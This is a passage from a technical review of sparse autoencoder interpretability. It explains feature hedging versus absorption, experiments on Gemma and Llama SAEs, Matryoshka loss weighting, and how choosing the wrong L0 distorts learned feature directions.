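| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | f₁ − 0.1 f₂ | 0.2 f₂ | Both contain a negative amount of f₂ |

In the independent case, the trained bias also matched the formula, at 0.2 f₂.

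The formula doesn't cover the encoder, since it takes the latent's firing as given. But a trained encoder can lower the error further by including some f₂. If f₂ occurs only with f₁, this makes the latent fire more strongly when f₂ is present, which is when the reconstruction needs a larger activation. With a free encoder and no sparsity penalty, the best single latent lies along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In the second case, that direction contains f₂ at 0.25 of f₁, which fits the trained SAE better than the formula's 0.2. In the third case, the ratio is 0.23 instead of the formula's 0.1. An earlier post on the same work, *Feature hedging*, reports almost as much mixing in the third case as in the second.

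A stronger sparsity penalty removes the mixing only when the correlation is positive and fairly weak. In that case, including f₂ makes the latent fire on some inputs where f₂ appears alone, which the penalty discourages. If f₂ never appears without f₁, including it doesn't change how often the latent fires, and a negative f₂ component can't make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent works better in the positively and negatively correlated cases, where the SAE then recovered both features exactly. When f₂ occurs only with f₁, however, a second latent leads to absorption.

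### What a later component receives

Suppose that f₂ is present 80% of the time when f₁ is, and never without f₁. The best decoder direction is then f₁ + 0.8 f₂. In the table, a later component reads f₂, so r = f₂.

| Activation | Input from the model | Input from the reconstruction | Input after ablating the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A more flexible encoder reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. *Feature hedging* gives an exact solution for a latent with tied weights and no biases, whose direction contains 0.88 as much f₂ as f₁. When only f₁ is present, the component that reads f₁ receives 0.56 from the reconstruction instead of 1, and the component that reads f₂ receives 0.50 instead of 0. When both features are present, the two components receive 1.06 and 0.93 instead of 1 each.

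Because the latent fires whenever f₁ is present, a researcher would probably label it f₁. Ablating it on an input that contains only f₁ also subtracts 0.8 f₂, which was never there. A ReLU neuron that was already off would stay off, but if r is a row of the unembedding, the token's logit falls and the researcher might conclude that f₁ normally promotes that token. Steering with the latent adds 0.8 units of f₂ for every unit of f₁. An attribution graph would also show a connection of 0.8 from this latent to the component on every input where the latent fires. When f₂ is absent, the reconstruction error contributes −0.8 and cancels it.

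Hedging may explain some of the side effects of steering described earlier. Duan could partly predict these side effects before steering, using measurements that include how often latents fire together. Latents that mix correlated features would behave this way, but so would accurate latents for features that the model reads along overlapping directions. Duan did not try to separate these two explanations.

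### How hedging differs from absorption

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use fewer or weaker latents | Squared error, when the SAE lacks a latent for a feature |
| General latent's encoder | Contains a negative amount of the specific feature | Contains a positive amount |
| General latent's decoder | Clean | Contains a positive amount |
| Effect of widening the SAE | Usually worse | Less hedging |

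The table covers features in a hierarchy, where both problems can arise. Hedging needs only a correlation, and its sign follows the correlation's.

Hedging in the sense used here can occur even when a latent's encoder and decoder directions are identical. In the tied solution above, the cosine between them is 1, but both have a cosine of only 0.75 with f₁. The median encoder-decoder cosine of 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues report therefore doesn't rule out this kind of hedging. They argue from that figure that hedging can't explain their results, but they describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions.

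Feature hedging limits what the first section's comparison of equal pushes can show. That latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, so pushes along them have the same effect. If a component reads exactly along f₁, a push along f₁ would affect it about a third more than an equal push along the SAE direction. The experiment would therefore favour the answer "neither", even though the model reads and writes the feature along a single direction. Finding out that it uses a single direction would require an estimate of f₁ from a source other than this SAE.

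### Looking for hedging in larger SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of hedging. If an SAE gains a latent for f₂, the latents that previously contained f₂ should lose it. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, then continued training two versions of each, one with 64 new latents and one without. For each original latent, they took the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the new latents' decoder directions. They then subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions and averaged over the original latents to get what they call the hedging degree.

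The experiment used decoder directions because absorption leaves a general latent's decoder unchanged. It therefore doesn't test whether hedging affects both directions equally in language models. The evidence for that comes from toy models.

For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree fell as width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. Layer and sparsity affected it less. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages the positive kind of mixing.

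Part of the trend with width may come from the measure. Adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest SAE by half and the largest by 0.1%, so the average latent in the largest would probably change less in any case. The random baseline is also weak, because decoder directions tend to point along the directions in which activations vary most. A baseline that matches the covariance of the activations would be fairer, as in the plateau experiments.

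In a smaller experiment in *Feature hedging*, an SAE grew from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. About 40% to 50% of the change in existing latents lay in the space of the new ones, far more than the roughly 2% for a random space of the same size. Chanin and colleagues also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS files in HTML, and the existing latent that lost most of its direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used in such links. Hedging should affect this kind of pair, but this is only one example.

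Synthetic data with known features allows a more direct check. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and recommends SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Strengthening the correlations between features made the SAEs explain more of the variance but detect individual features slightly less well. Hedging would produce both changes, because one latent can represent several correlated features. The best SAEs detected features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.97. Hedging probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the data also contain hierarchies and overlapping feature directions.

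### The trade-off in Matryoshka SAEs

The small inner dictionaries that help Matryoshka SAEs avoid absorption are in effect narrow SAEs, so they are especially prone to hedging. This trade-off affects SAEs in current use because, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Gemma 3 use a Matryoshka loss.

Hedging adds specific features to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two effects cancel by multiplying the loss of each inner dictionary by a weight β. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, β = 0 gave absorption, a very large β gave hedging, and β = 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly.

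A small β improves the general latent's decoder by weakening the hedging itself. Cancellation can't explain the improvement, because absorption leaves that decoder clean, with no negative component to offset the hedging. Suppose a specific feature accompanies the general one 15% of the time, the general latent fires at 1 whenever its feature is present, and an outer latent can correct the reconstruction when the specific feature appears. The share of the specific feature in the general decoder that minimizes the loss is then 0.15 if only the inner loss counts, but about 0.03 if β = 0.25.

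A single weight β can't suit every feature. When the three specific features occurred with the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best β still left slight absorption of the rarest and slight hedging of the most common.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each inner dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE scored better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, on feature splitting and on a test of whether removing latents affects one concept without affecting others. Absorption stayed low. But scores on a related test, which removes an unwanted concept from a classifier, were better with larger weights for the inner dictionaries, and the researchers couldn't explain the disagreement.

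Changing the error measure has been less successful. Squared error is lower for several small mistakes than for one large one, so a latent lowers the loss by including a little f₂ all the time. *Feature hedging* proposes "snap loss", which switches partway through training from the squared length of the error to its plain length. This removed hedging in simple toy models but failed when correlations were stronger, or when a general feature never appeared without a specific one. It made no clear difference in language-model SAEs.

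### Too few or too many active latents

An SAE can also mix features when it has a latent for each one but too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this by varying L0, the average number of active latents. Their smallest toy model has five orthogonal features, of which two are present on average. They started an SAE at the exact solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth, and the decoder directions of their latents each picked up some of the fifth feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

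In a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed sparsity, as researchers commonly do, would therefore favour the SAE with incorrect directions.

In a small example from the paper, f₁ appears alone on 40% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 40%, and only one of the SAE's two latents can fire at a time. With the correct directions, the SAE misses f₂ whenever both features are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6 f₁ + 0.4 f₂ instead, the error falls to about 0.15.

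Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for a tied TopK SAE without biases, the correct solution isn't a local minimum if some inputs contain more than k features. In the proof, adding a positive amount of a missed feature to a latent's direction lowers the error if that feature ever occurs with the latent's own, whatever their correlation. Yet in the small toy model, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The proof's lack of biases probably explains the difference. In the derivation at the start of this section, removing b_dec changes the best decoder to f₁ + P(f₂ given f₁) f₂. The coefficient of f₂ is then never negative, and it is zero only if the features never occur together.

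Setting L0 too high also mixes features. In the 50-feature model, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while an L0 of 5 distorted all of them. Ordinary hedging can occur even at the correct L0. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, but the latents still contained parts of features that had no latent of their own.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions as a sign of mixing, since latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best around that L0. They estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the average cosine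 is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, which makes it better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one.

If the estimate is about right, many of the SAEs in earlier sections were too sparse. For example, the Matryoshka comparison in the previous section used about 40 active latents at the same layer. The results also support the earlier suggestion that mixing makes the decoder directions of low-L0 SAEs for GPT-2 small more influential.

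Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing also contributes to disappointing steering results. Steering with a mixed latent may add a combination of features that never occur together in real text, or add the negative of a feature's direction, which may not represent anything in the model. They did not run steering experiments to test this.
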